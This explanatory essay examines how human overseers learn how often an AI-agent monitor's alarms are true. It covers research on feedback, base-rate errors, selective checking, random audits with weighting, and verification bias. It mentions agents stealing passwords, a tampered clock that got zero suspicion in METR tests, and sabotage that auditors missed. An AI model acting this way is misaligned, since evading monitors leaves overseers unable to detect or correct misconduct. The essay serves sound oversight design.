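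In experiments on multiple-cue probability learning, people repeatedly predict an outcome from a set of cues and then find out what it was. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled five decades of lens-model research, covering 259 tasks from 78 papers. The average correlation between judgement and truth was 0.55. The weights people gave the cues matched the real weights less well when there were more than three cues. The average $G$, which measures this match, was 0.71 for those tasks and 0.88 for simpler ones. Experts matched the real weights no better than novices once the analysis allowed for differences between the tasks, although they applied their own weights more consistently.

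People improved with practice. In the 163 tasks measured before and after learning, the correlation rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 cases. But Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback helped. Earlier research they reviewed had found such feedback useful in simple tasks with two cues, but sometimes harmful in uncertain tasks.

Overseers learn slowly from outcome feedback because a single result is weak evidence of whether a rule is good. Suppose an overseer suspects that alarms involving a password file are true 20% of the time, compared with 8.3% for alarms in general. The next such alarm has an 80% chance of being false if the overseer is right, and a 91.7% chance if the file makes no difference. A false alarm is likely either way, so it barely helps the overseer tell which is the case. An overseer who takes it as proof that the file doesn't matter will drop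 a good rule, and may pick it up again after the next true alarm. This wavering lowers $R_s$, the consistency term, even if the average weights are right.

Telling people how the cues relate to the truth works better. Researchers call this task information. In the running example, it might be a note that one in five alarms involving a password file is true. A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor suggested that task information was the useful part of more elaborate kinds of feedback. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) tested this idea on 133 students who predicted how many games baseball teams would win.

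The students came back a week later, received one of several kinds of feedback or none, and made the predictions again. Those who received task information did better than those who received no feedback. Telling students how they had weighted the cues didn't help, either on its own or when added to the task information.

Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people learned more when they had task information. The later version of their analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covered 249 tasks and found the same. The baseball prediction experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because it assigned the feedback at random, whereas the pooled tasks differed in many other ways.

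The evidence is less encouraging for cues that are simply present or absent, as many details of an alarm are. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* reports an experiment in which 972 people each worked through 300 cases with such cues. None of the extra types of feedback improved their performance, and all made it worse except feedback on the percentage they had got right.

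*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* offers an explanation, based on three further experiments. With yes-or-no cues, feedback can help if it lets people work out whether a cue makes an outcome more or less likely. An overseer hardly needs feedback to see that an opened password file is a bad sign. Feedback would be more useful for learning whether an unusually long session makes an alarm more or less likely to be true, which is less obvious.

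### Base-rate errors that survive experience

An overseer who finds out whether each alarm was right learns the base rate from direct experience. Koehler noted that this kind of experience tends to make people give base rates more weight. But it doesn't always stop them from giving base rates too little weight.

In *From Conditioning to Category Learning* (Gluck and Bower, 1988), students diagnosed a long series of fictional patients and saw the correct diagnosis after each one. Each patient had one of two diseases and some combination of four symptoms. One disease was three times as common as the other. The symptom most typical of the rare disease appeared in 60% of patients with that disease and 20% of patients with the common one.

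Among 100 patients, then, 15 of the 25 with the rare disease had the symptom, and so did 15 of the 75 with the common disease. Based on that symptom alone, a patient was equally likely to have either disease. Yet after all that practice, the students judged the rare disease more likely.

Gluck and Bower showed that the error-correction rule produces the same mistake when a prediction combines several cues. In their version, a person predicts the disease by adding up the weights of all the symptoms present, then adjusts all of those weights by the same error. The other symptoms mostly point to the common disease. When a patient with the rare disease has one of them as well as the typical symptom, the prediction leans too far towards the common disease, and the correction raises the typical symptom's weight. That weight ends up positive, which partly makes up for the other symptoms, but when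 the typical symptom appears alone, there are no other symptoms to offset it.

The same thing could happen with alarms. Suppose the agent opened a password file in 54 of the 90 sessions with true alarms and in 54 of the 999 with false ones. An alarm with this detail would be equally likely to be true or false. An overseer who learned as the students did would think it was probably true, because the detail is typical of real misconduct.

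Goodie and Fantino (1996), in *Learning to Commit or Avoid the Base-Rate Error*, found that whether people learn to use the base rate depends on what they already associate with the cue. Participants repeated a version of the taxi problem many times, each time seeing a cue of known accuracy and then choosing between two answers. When the cue and the answers were all colours, participants kept following the cue too often, even though they could see from the results how common each answer was. They learned to take the base rate into account when the cue had no earlier connection with either answer.

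An alarm labelled "credential theft" is more like the matching colours, since the label already means misconduct to the reader. The experiment didn't involve alarms, but if its result carries over, an overseer could see hundreds of these alarms turn out false and still give the label too much weight. With a neutral code in place of the label, overseers might learn more easily how often the alarms are right, but each alarm would be harder to understand.

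### Why responses don't reveal beliefs

Much of the research on alarms recorded people's behavior but not their beliefs. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none.

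Matching suggests that the students had a good idea of the PPV, because they would have struggled to answer a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true without some sense of that figure. But matching is a poor way to use that knowledge. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, and ignoring a false alarm is worth as much as answering a true one. A student who answers a random 75% of alarms makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while one who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. In the running example, an overseer who matched by suspending the agent after a random 8.3% of alarms would stop about 7 of the 90 bad sessions and interrupt harmless work about 83 times.

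A student who wrongly believed that half the alarms were true, but was too busy to answer most of them, might also answer 25%. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the 1995 article, reports that the difficulty of the main task did change response rates modestly in this experiment, as did the urgency of the alarm.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings with different PPVs. Participants did a tracking task at the same time, and earned bonuses or paid penalties for their performance on both. They responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low PPVs, their response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow, so an average would have described few of the responses.

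Getty and colleagues concluded that the participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the payoffs, so the participants were probably not badly wrong about the PPV. It also means that someone with an accurate belief about the PPV can sensibly respond slowly, and would respond faster with the same belief if the penalty for delay were larger.

When checking an alarm takes almost no effort, people's responses may not show how reliable they believe the alarm is. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had sixty students steer a simulated mining drill while a tone told them when a cart in a hidden window was full. The four versions of the alarm ranged from one with a 91% hit rate and a 15% false-positive rate to one with a 67% hit rate and a 3% false-positive rate. Students responded to about 97% of the tones, with no significant difference between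 the versions.

The scoring explains why. Students lost at most 3 points for each second they looked away from the drill and earned 100 for finding a full cart, so a two-second look was worthwhile if more than about 6% of the tones were true. More than half were true in every version, so a student could follow the best strategy without knowing which alarm they had. Zuniga and colleagues also built a computer model that learned only which actions had earned points and did not store how reliable the alarm was. It reproduced the differences in how often students switched windows after a tone almost perfectly.

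Even people's stated confidence in an alarm can depend on things unrelated to it. Gilson, Mouloua and colleagues (2001), in *Behavioral Influences of Proximal Alarms*, told people that an alarm was true 50% or 60% of the time, then added other, unexplained alarms nearby. Confidence in the alarm, or the rate of response to it, ranged from 23% to 97%. An overseer with several monitors on one screen might judge each one partly by the alarms from the others.

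People's beliefs can also become more accurate without their behaviour changing. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who received extra information had more accurate beliefs about an AI's recommendations than participants who didn't, but both groups moved towards the recommendations by about the same amount. Measuring only behaviour would have missed what the first group learned.

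*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) recorded what people believed about an AI's accuracy separately from whether they handed it the task, in every round. Before the first round, participants also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. For anyone who follows the error-correction rule, the difference between those two answers is the learning rate. Someone who would estimate the AI's accuracy at 70% after a right answer and 60% after a wrong one has a rate of 0.1. An employer could ask an overseer the same two questions before the first alarm.

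### The drift to all or nothing

With experience, many people start responding to every alarm in the same way. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students complete 100 rounds of a tracking task while also looking for people in photographs from a simulated drone. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe", and students could open the photographs to check, which took time away from the tracking task. The aid was right in 70% of its "danger" announcements and 84% of its "safe" ones. Students weren't told these figures but got feedback on their performance after every round.

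Schuler and Yang counted how often students reported a threat after an alarm without opening the photographs. On average, this rose from 29% of alarms in the first quarter of the experiment to 54% in the last. This was closer to 70%, so the group seemed to be learning to match.

Most individual students used an extreme strategy, meaning they followed the alarm without checking it either more than 90% or less than 10% of the time. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) used the same limits. The number of students with an extreme strategy rose from 23 of 41 in the first quarter to 31 in the last. In the last quarter, these students were split almost evenly between those who nearly always followed the alarm unchecked and those who almost never did, so averaging the two groups produced a figure that looked like matching.

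Most of the change was towards following the aid. Only four students nearly always followed its alarms at the start, compared with 15 or 16 at the end. The number who nearly always went along with it when it gave no alarm rose from 8 to 20. This was reasonable, because their tracking scores improved while their threat detection scores stayed about the same. The students who almost never followed an alarm unchecked weren't necessarily ignoring it, since they may have opened the photographs each time. Two students could both believe that 70% of the alarms were true, yet one might nearly always follow them and the other almost never, because one minded the interruption more.

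It isn't clear why extreme strategies were so much more common here than in the 1995 experiment, where only about 10% of the students used one. Schuler and Yang measured unchecked responses, while Bliss and colleagues counted responses of any kind, and the tasks were different. In both experiments, alarms were true far more often than in the running example, where the PPV is 8.3%. At that PPV, an overseer who drifts to an extreme seems more likely to ignore the alarms than to obey them.

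The students got feedback whatever strategy they chose. But an overseer who stops opening alarms no longer finds out which ones were true, so if an unlucky run of false alarms lowers their estimate of how often alarms are right, that estimate may never recover.

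## Choosing which cases to check

Few workplaces can check every alarm, and cases that raise no alarm get even less attention because nothing prompts anyone to review them. Because this feedback is selective, an overseer can work with a monitor for years and still misjudge how often its alarms are correct.

The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analysed the problem in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) and summarised their analysis in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). An employer who rejects applicants never finds out how they would have done in the job. Those who are hired may do well for reasons unrelated to the employer's judgement, perhaps because most applicants were capable or because being hired and trained made them so. The employer sees their successes and grows more confident. Einhorn and Hogarth modelled this process formally and found that people could become and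 remain overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

Alarms that are mostly false create the same problem. In the running example, an overseer who tossed a coin to decide which alarms to dismiss would be right in eleven of every twelve dismissals. The mistaken one would usually leave no sign, at least until someone used the stolen password.

Acting on a judgement can also change the outcome. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who gives better service to customers who look like good tippers. They do tip well, but the service may be the reason. The waiter could find out by giving some of them bad service and some apparent poor tippers good service, at the risk of losing tips. Similarly, if an alarm warns that an agent is about to copy a password, an overseer who suspends the agent immediately won't learn whether it would have done so. Reading the logs of finished sessions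 avoids this problem, but takes time that the overseer could spend on alarms that look more serious.

### How a low estimate locks itself in

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that anyone who repeats what has worked and avoids what hasn't will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are. They called this the hot stove effect, after a cat Mark Twain described that sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

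Suppose 25% of a monitor's alarms are true. The overseer starts out believing that 50% are, updates this belief by the error-correction rule at a learning rate of 0.1, and ignores all alarms once the belief drops below 20%. There is a 7.5% chance that the first nine alarms are all false, which would lower the belief to 19.4%. The overseer would then stop checking, so the belief would stay at 19.4% permanently.

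An overseer stops checking soonest after nine false alarms in a row. Even without such a run, the overseer's belief will eventually fall below 20%, because a belief that follows this rule never settles. Overseers with these habits stop checking after about 28 alarms on average, and hardly any such overseers would still be checking after 100.

Good luck does less lasting damage than bad luck, because an overseer whose estimate is too high keeps checking and so corrects it, while one whose estimate is too low stops making the checks that would raise it. If the first nine alarms were all true, the estimate would rise to about 81%, but after 20 more alarms it would have fallen to about 32% on average.

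An overseer who overestimates the PPV corrects the belief by checking alarms, but only until it falls low enough that they stop checking. If this overseer had the running example's monitor, with a PPV of 8.3%, the belief would stay between 18% and 20%, more than twice the true figure. The mistake would make no difference at first, since the overseer ignores alarms whenever the PPV is below 20%. But if misconduct later became ten times as common and the PPV rose to 47.6%, the overseer wouldn't notice, because they would no longer be checking.

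Overseers are especially likely to fall into this trap when true alarms are rare. Suppose an overseer in the running example starts with the correct estimate, that 8.3% of alarms are true, and stops checking if the estimate falls below 5%. Five false alarms in a row are enough to make the overseer stop, and there is a 65% chance that the first five alarms will all be false.

Denrell and March found that slower learning reduces the bias. With a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the overseer who started at 50% would need 18 false alarms in a row to drop below 20%, and the chance of starting with such a run is 0.6%. But slow learners stay longer with options that really are bad. If none of the alarms were true, this overseer would make 18 useless checks instead of nine. In this example, slower learning also only delays the trap, because the belief still fluctuates enough to fall below 20%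 eventually.

Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when a low opinion of an option leads people to sample it less rather than stop altogether. Suppose two teams use monitors with a PPV of 25%, and each team checks 20 alarms. One finds seven true alarms (35%) and the other finds three (15%), so both are ten points off. The team with the higher estimate decides the alarms deserve attention and checks 80 more, while the other checks only 12 more. If a quarter of these new alarms are true, the first team ends up with 27 out of 100, which is two points too high, and the second with 6 out of 32 (about 19%), which is still six points too low.

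Denrell also showed that most learners who follow Bayes' rule will underestimate an option's value if they choose their samples this way. So even an overseer who makes no arithmetic mistakes would probably underestimate how often the alarms are right.

Experiments suggest that the trap depends on what people have to gain or lose. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents. The computer made the first 16 draws, taking 12 balls from one bag and four from the other in the same mix of colours, which was meant to make one bag seem better. Participants then chose for themselves.

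In one experiment with 300 participants, one colour earned points and the other earned nothing, and participants showed no sign of a lasting bias. In another, one colour brought a loss and the other brought nothing. These participants showed signs of a lasting preference for one bag, in their choices and in their estimates of what each bag contained.

An overseer's job is closer to the second experiment, because the overseer is mostly trying to avoid losses and ignoring an alarm usually seems to do no harm. The participants saw the result of every draw, but an overseer who ignores an alarm often sees no result, which should make a wrong belief even harder to correct.

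### What people assume about the cases they skip

An overseer who ignores an alarm may fill in the missing result themselves, instead of leaving their belief unchanged as we have assumed so far. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) had people use four facts about each of a set of fictional companies to predict which would make a profit. Half the companies were profitable. One group saw 120 cases and learned the result of every one. The other group saw 240 cases but learned the results only for the companies they selected. Each group had 32 people, according to Ghaffarzadegan (2008) in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*.

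In a final test without feedback, people who had seen every result selected 52% of the companies, close to the true share of profitable ones, while those who had seen results only for their own selections chose 33%. Elwin and colleagues proposed that people use what they called constructivist coding, treating a missing result as if it had matched their expectation. Someone who rejects a company expects it to lose money and then remembers it as one that did. A model based on this idea predicted a selection rate of 34%.

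Despite this caution, Elwin and colleagues found that selective feedback did not impair performance. But the group with selective feedback had twice as many cases to learn from, so the comparison is weak evidence about an overseer who dismisses half the alarms and gets no extra ones to make up for the lost information.

Three later experiments also supported constructivist coding. Whether participants saw an outcome depended on their own decision in some conditions and on the outcome itself in others. In both cases, they seemed to store the most likely outcome in place of the missing one.

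The more serious problem for an overseer is the effect on beliefs about how common true cases are. *Living and Learning* (2012) reports two experiments in which people hired job applicants and found out only how the ones they hired turned out. People who hired fewer applicants came to believe that fewer were suitable.

Participants told to perform well hired few applicants and kept their incorrect initial beliefs, while those told to learn hired more applicants, saw a more representative group, and revised their beliefs. An employer might therefore get better estimates by setting aside some of the overseer's time for learning about the monitor, separate from catching misconduct.

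People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the cases they skip resemble the ones they see. In *What you see*, Enke compared people who saw all the evidence on screen with people who had equivalent information but had to allow for how the evidence had been selected. Many in the second group did not. Their final estimates tended to be too high if the first number they saw was above 100 and too low if it was below 100. The error remained after they received some feedback on their answers.

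In the running example, one of the two mistakes raises the estimate and the other lowers it. Suppose 189 of the 1,089 alarms have a high suspicion score and 900 have a low one. Of the 90 true alarms, 60 have high scores and 30 have low scores. An overseer opens only the 189 high-score alarms and finds the 60 true ones.

| What the overseer assumes about the 900 unopened alarms | Estimated PPV |
|---|---|
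| They are true as often as the opened ones | 31.7% |
| They are all false | 5.5% |
| The real figure: 30 of them are true | 8.3% |

It's hard to predict which mistake a particular overseer will make. In three recent experiments on learning from biased samples, many participants behaved as if they compared each new case with remembered ones, and most of them filled in the missing results. Nearly as many participants behaved as if they had worked out how the sample was biased and corrected for it. People tended to keep the same approach across tasks, though they relied more on remembered cases when they were less sure how the task worked.

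People can also take into account why cases are missing. In four experiments, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019, *Selective sampling and inductive inference*) found that people drew different conclusions from identical samples when given different reasons why other cases were left out. An overseer who knows that a colleague opened only high-score alarms may therefore interpret the results more sensibly than one who sees only the totals.

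Overseers who assume that the alarms they skipped were false can also come to demand more and more evidence before opening one. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a person who acts when a case looks suspicious enough and adjusts that standard after each mistake. Acting on a harmless case raises the standard, and failing to act on a real one should lower it. But someone who sees no results for skipped cases, and assumes they were all harmless, never discovers the real ones they missed, so their standard can only rise.

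The simulation could reproduce the company experiment's 33% selection rate across a wide range of skill levels, as long as the simulated people were too confident about the cases they had rejected. This is fairly weak evidence, because Ghaffarzadegan had three settings to adjust and only one result to match.

*Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) found that selective feedback did less damage to decisions in an experiment with base rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Participants who saw every result performed best, but after 300 cases they were only slightly ahead of those who saw results only when they said yes. Selective feedback made people say yes less often at base rates of 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.2, people with selective feedback ended up saying yes about as often as those with full feedback, but took longer to get there.

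A similar experiment, modelled on passenger screening, also found only a modest advantage for full feedback. Selective feedback didn't reduce the number of searches when the base rate was 0.1. These low base rates are the closest to the running example, where 8.3% of alarms are true, so selective feedback might not make an overseer more reluctant to open alarms. But even an overseer who makes good decisions about individual alarms can have a poor idea of how many are true overall. If slow learning is the main problem at low base rates, it could still be serious, because an overseer may take months to see as many results as the participants saw in one experiment.

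### Checking at random and weighting the results

Statisticians and computer scientists call the same problem "selective labels". *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant is released, and that lenders don't learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. The simplest approach is to use only the cases with known results, but this can hide a model's mistakes completely. In one of the paper's examples, after the model makes its selections, everyone whose outcome is known has the same feature and the same good outcome, so the data contain no failures to train it on.

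The solution is to give every alarm a known chance of being checked. The overseer can check suspicious alarms more often, as long as they choose at random among the suspicious alarms and among the rest. They then weight each result by one divided by the alarm's chance of being checked, so an alarm with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten alarms.

Suppose the overseer has time for 200 checks and picks 150 of the 189 high-score alarms and 50 of the 900 low-score ones, at random within each group. On average, 47.6 of the high-score alarms checked and 1.7 of the low-score ones will be true. The raw share of true alarms is then 49.3 out of 200, or almost 25%, which is three times the real PPV.

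Each high-score alarm checked represents 189/150, or 1.26, alarms, and each low-score alarm checked represents 900/50, or 18. Multiplying by these weights turns the 47.6 true alarms among the high-score checks into 60 and the 1.7 among the low-score checks into 30 (using unrounded figures). The estimated total is 90 true alarms out of 1,089, or 8.3%.

In any one month, the estimate will be somewhat off, mainly because it depends heavily on a few low-score alarms. With 48 true alarms among the high-score checks and two among the low-score ones, the estimate is 8.9%. If only one of the low-score checks finds a true alarm, the estimate drops to 7.2%, and if none do, it drops to 5.6%.

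The overseer can choose how to balance catching misconduct against measuring the PPV. In the table, "typical error" is how far the weighted estimate would usually be from 8.3%.

| How the overseer uses 200 checks | True alarms found | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,089 alarms | 17 | 1.8 points |
| 150 high-score, 50 low-score | 49 | 2.1 points |
| 70 high-score, 130 low-score | 27 | 1.4 points |
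| All 189 high-score, 11 low-score | 60 | 4.4 points |

Splitting the checks 150 and 50 looks like a good compromise. The overseer finds almost three times as many true alarms as with purely random checks, and the estimate is only slightly less accurate. Checking every high-score alarm would find 11 more, but the typical error would double. If the overseer checked no low-score alarms, weighting couldn't help, because no results would represent the 900 low-score alarms.

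The choice within each group has to be random. If a reviewer picked the 50 low-score alarms that looked most suspicious and five turned out to be true, weighting would count them as 90 and raise the estimated PPV to about 14%. It's safer for a computer to draw the cases and record each one's chance of selection before anyone looks at them.

It is much harder to work out each case's chance of selection after the fact. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tests several methods on loan data with ten simulated loan officers, whose decisions depend partly on information that isn't in the data. One method estimates each case's chance of selection from the recorded information and weights the results accordingly. This can correct for the recorded reasons behind a decision but not for the missing ones. An analyst who later estimates weights from suspicion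 scores has the same problem if reviewers opened alarms because of a hunch.

The paper's methods rely on each case having gone to a randomly chosen loan officer. Overseers could likewise send alarms to reviewers at random, so that each reviewer should receive about the same share of true ones. Suppose one reviewer opens a few alarms and finds true ones equal to 5% of all those received, while another opens many more and finds 7%. The first reviewer probably left about two true alarms unopened for every hundred received. This comparison doesn't reveal true alarms that neither reviewer opened, so random checks are still better where the employer can arrange them.

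Random checks also help an overseer who has wrongly stopped checking alarms to start again. Suppose the overseer who gave up when their PPV estimate fell to 19.4% opened a random one in ten of the ignored alarms. If the real PPV were 25%, they would find a true alarm after about 40 alarms on average, counting the unopened ones. That would usually raise their estimate back above 20%, and they would resume normal checking.

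### Why some silent cases need checking too

An overseer can measure the monitor's PPV, the share of its alarms that are right, by checking only the sessions it flagged. But this won't reveal the bad sessions the monitor missed. Every bad session the overseer finds will be one the monitor flagged, so the monitor's hit rate will appear to be 100%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors often confirm a disease with an invasive procedure such as a biopsy, which they are more likely to perform after a positive test result. Patients who have the disease but test negative may never get a confirmed diagnosis. If researchers evaluate the test using only patients who had the procedure, they leave out many of the cases it missed, so the test looks better at detecting the disease than it is. They also leave out many healthy patients who tested negative, which makes the false-positive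 rate look too high.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed how to correct for this in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983). Their method uses the total numbers of positive and negative results to estimate what verifying everyone would have shown. It assumes that the decision to verify depended only on the test result and other recorded facts. If doctors also acted on an unrecorded impression that a patient looked ill, the correction can still be wrong.

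In the running example, suppose reviewers open all 1,089 alarms and a random 1% of the silent sessions, which is 989 sessions. On average, these 989 sessions contain 0.1 misses. The opened cases alone would suggest a hit rate of 99.9% and a false-positive rate of about 50%, but the real figures are 90% and 1%. Weighting each opened silent session by 100 gives the right totals on average, which are ten misses and 98,901 harmless silent sessions.

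But one month of these checks can't measure the hit rate. The reviewers will usually find no misses, which gives an estimate of 100%. If they find one, it will count as 100 misses, and the estimate will drop to 47%.

The random checks are more useful for discovering that something has gone badly wrong. Suppose the agents start misbehaving in 1% of sessions, in a new way that the monitor doesn't recognise. The 989 silent sessions would then contain about ten examples. An overseer who opened only alarms could see nothing unusual, even with about 1,000 bad sessions every month.

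To find ordinary misses, the reviewers should look more often at sessions that nearly set off an alarm. Suppose 2,000 silent sessions scored just below the threshold, and six of the ten misses are among them. Checking 500 of these would find 1.5 misses on average, compared with about 0.05 for 500 chosen from all the silent sessions. These checks would also show what would happen if the developer lowered the threshold, since these sessions would then set off alarms.

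Reviewers still have to check some of the silent sessions further below the threshold. In METR's tests, the run with the tampered clock got a suspicion score of zero, so reviewers who looked only just below the threshold would never have opened it.

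## Judging whether an alarm was true

To judge whether an alarm was true, someone has to read the session and record a verdict. The overseer's estimate of the PPV (the share of alarms that are right) is therefore the share of checked alarms that reviewers marked "true". Random sampling and weighting can't correct for wrong verdicts or for reviewers who mean different things by "true".

### Deciding what counts as true

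An alarm can be accurate and still require no action. A monitor may correctly report that an agent opened a password file, but the agent did so because the user had asked it to repair the login page. A hospital patient's blood oxygen may drop below the alarm limit but recover before a nurse reaches the bed.

Suppose that in 240 of the running example's 999 false alarms, the agent did what the monitor reported but had the user's permission, and that in 60 of the 90 true alarms, another safeguard had already blocked the agent, so only 30 alarms need a response. Three teams could then report very different PPVs for the same monitor in the same month, depending on which alarms they count as true.

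| What the team counts as a true alarm | True alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did what the alarm described | 330 | 30.3% |
| The agent did it without permission | 90 | 8.3% |
| The agent did it without permission, and someone still has to respond | 30 | 2.8% |

These teams all counted correctly. Engineers testing how well the monitor reads the logs may want the 30.3% figure, and a manager deciding how many people to keep on call may want the 2.8%. But anyone who compared the teams' figures would draw the wrong conclusion about the monitor.

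The overseer can prevent this by writing a rule for judging alarms before anyone reviews one. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, gave such a rule to people judging whether a researcher had sabotaged a project. The rule defined sabotage as any deliberate action that would lead the experiment to a wrong main conclusion. It also listed what to ignore, including mistakes the researcher had corrected in time, messy code, known gaps in the logs, and reasonable errors that left the main conclusion unchanged.

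The word "deliberate" makes that definition hard to apply, because a log shows what someone did but often not why. As Shenoy and colleagues point out, honest research also contains errors and dead ends that can look suspicious. A rule about conduct is easier to apply than one about motives. For the running example, it might read:

- Record "true" if the log shows that the agent did something on the company's written list of misconduct without the user's permission, whether or not any harm followed.
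- Record "false" if the log shows that the agent didn't do it, or that the user had allowed it.
- Record "undecided" if 30 minutes of reading doesn't settle the question. Note what evidence would settle it and when to look again.

Without an "undecided" category, reviewers have to guess about unclear alarms, and nobody can later tell those guesses from firm verdicts. Suppose reviewers record 70 of the 1,089 alarms as true, 959 as false and 60 as undecided. The PPV would be 6.4% if none of the undecided alarms were true and 11.9% if all of them were. The overseer can report that range and narrow it as more evidence arrives.

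Leaving out the 60 undecided alarms gives a PPV of 70 out of 1,029, or 6.8%. This assumes that undecided alarms are true at the same rate as the rest, but hard cases may well be true more often. If 20 of the 60 were true, the PPV would be 8.3%.

People who oversee AI systems seem to want this kind of guidance. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants asked for a clear understanding of their responsibilities and tasks, and for ways to exchange views with other overseers.

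### When nobody knows how the case turned out

Even with a good rule, a reviewer often has no outside evidence of whether an alarm was true and has to rely on their own reading of the session. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three experiments on how people judge a model when they lack such evidence. Participants predicted whether people at speed dating events wanted to see their dates again, then saw the model's prediction and could change their own.

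The first experiment had 301 participants, none of whom learned the outcome of any case. Lu and Yin chose the first 20 cases from those where people in an earlier test had felt sure of their answers. One version of the model agreed with the majority's answer in 40% of these cases, another in 70% and a third in all of them, but every version was right 70% of the time.

In the next ten cases, all three versions made the same predictions. Participants who had seen the most agreement followed the model more often than those who had seen the least, and they thought it was more accurate. They were also more willing to follow it when it was wrong.

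In the second experiment, 466 participants also learned, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, they relied more on the more accurate model, and past agreement had no clear effect.

The third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about made people rely on it less, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed.

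A later study found a weaker effect. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. The algorithm agreed with them on one, five or nine of ten hard cases, and only some participants learned the outcomes. Agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the algorithm overall. Moving from one agreement to five did make people rely on it more in the hard cases, and more agreement made them more confident in their own predictions, but both effects appeared only among participants who hadn't learned the outcomes.

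The two results are compatible. Fogliato and colleagues varied the algorithm's agreement with participants on cases where people tended to be unsure, and people who are guessing have little reason to distrust an algorithm that contradicts them. They also told participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, so agreement may have had less influence on how participants judged it.

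An overseer who marks an alarm "false" because the session looks fine is partly measuring how often the monitor agrees with them. Suppose 30 of the 90 true alarms involve misconduct so well hidden that the overseer feels sure nothing happened. If the overseer makes no other mistakes, they will count 60 true alarms out of 1,089, or 5.5%. A worse monitor that missed those 30 sessions would raise 1,059 alarms and score 5.7%. The overseer would prefer the worse monitor, even though 8.3% of the better one's alarms are actually true.

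In Lu and Yin's second experiment, an overall accuracy figure was enough to override the influence of agreement. But that figure came from known outcomes. A PPV that an overseer calculates from their own impressions of which alarms were true would only summarize those impressions.

### How rarity changes verdicts

Reviewers' standards can also shift when true cases become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers showed some students fewer and fewer blue ones. By the end, these students called some dots blue that they would have called purple at the start.

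The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening, and when they played ethics board members deciding which research proposals to reject. As unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted earlier. In the dot experiments, warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the effect, nor did telling or paying them to be consistent. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. An overseer whose agents rarely misbehave could begin to count clumsy but harmless behaviour as misconduct.

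A well-known effect also works in the opposite direction. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching for rare targets miss many of them, which researchers now call the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the experiment, in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays. When few images contained a tool, the volunteers missed a larger share of the tools but raised fewer false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a fourfold increase in misses when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

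Experts also miss more cases when cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had radiologists read 100 breast scans, half of which showed cancer. They also mixed the same scans into the hospital's ordinary work over many months, where cancer was rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers during ordinary work, more than twice the rate when they read the scans as a separate set.

Which effect occurs seems to depend on whether people learn the right answers. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment with 51 people, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rare, participants called fewer dots blue if they were told after each dot whether they had been right, and more if they were not.

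Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice how many of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter about saying "blue". People without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and may compensate by saying it more. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a T among Ls. When targets were rare, people with feedback missed more of them, while people without feedback raised more false alarms and showed no clear change in misses.

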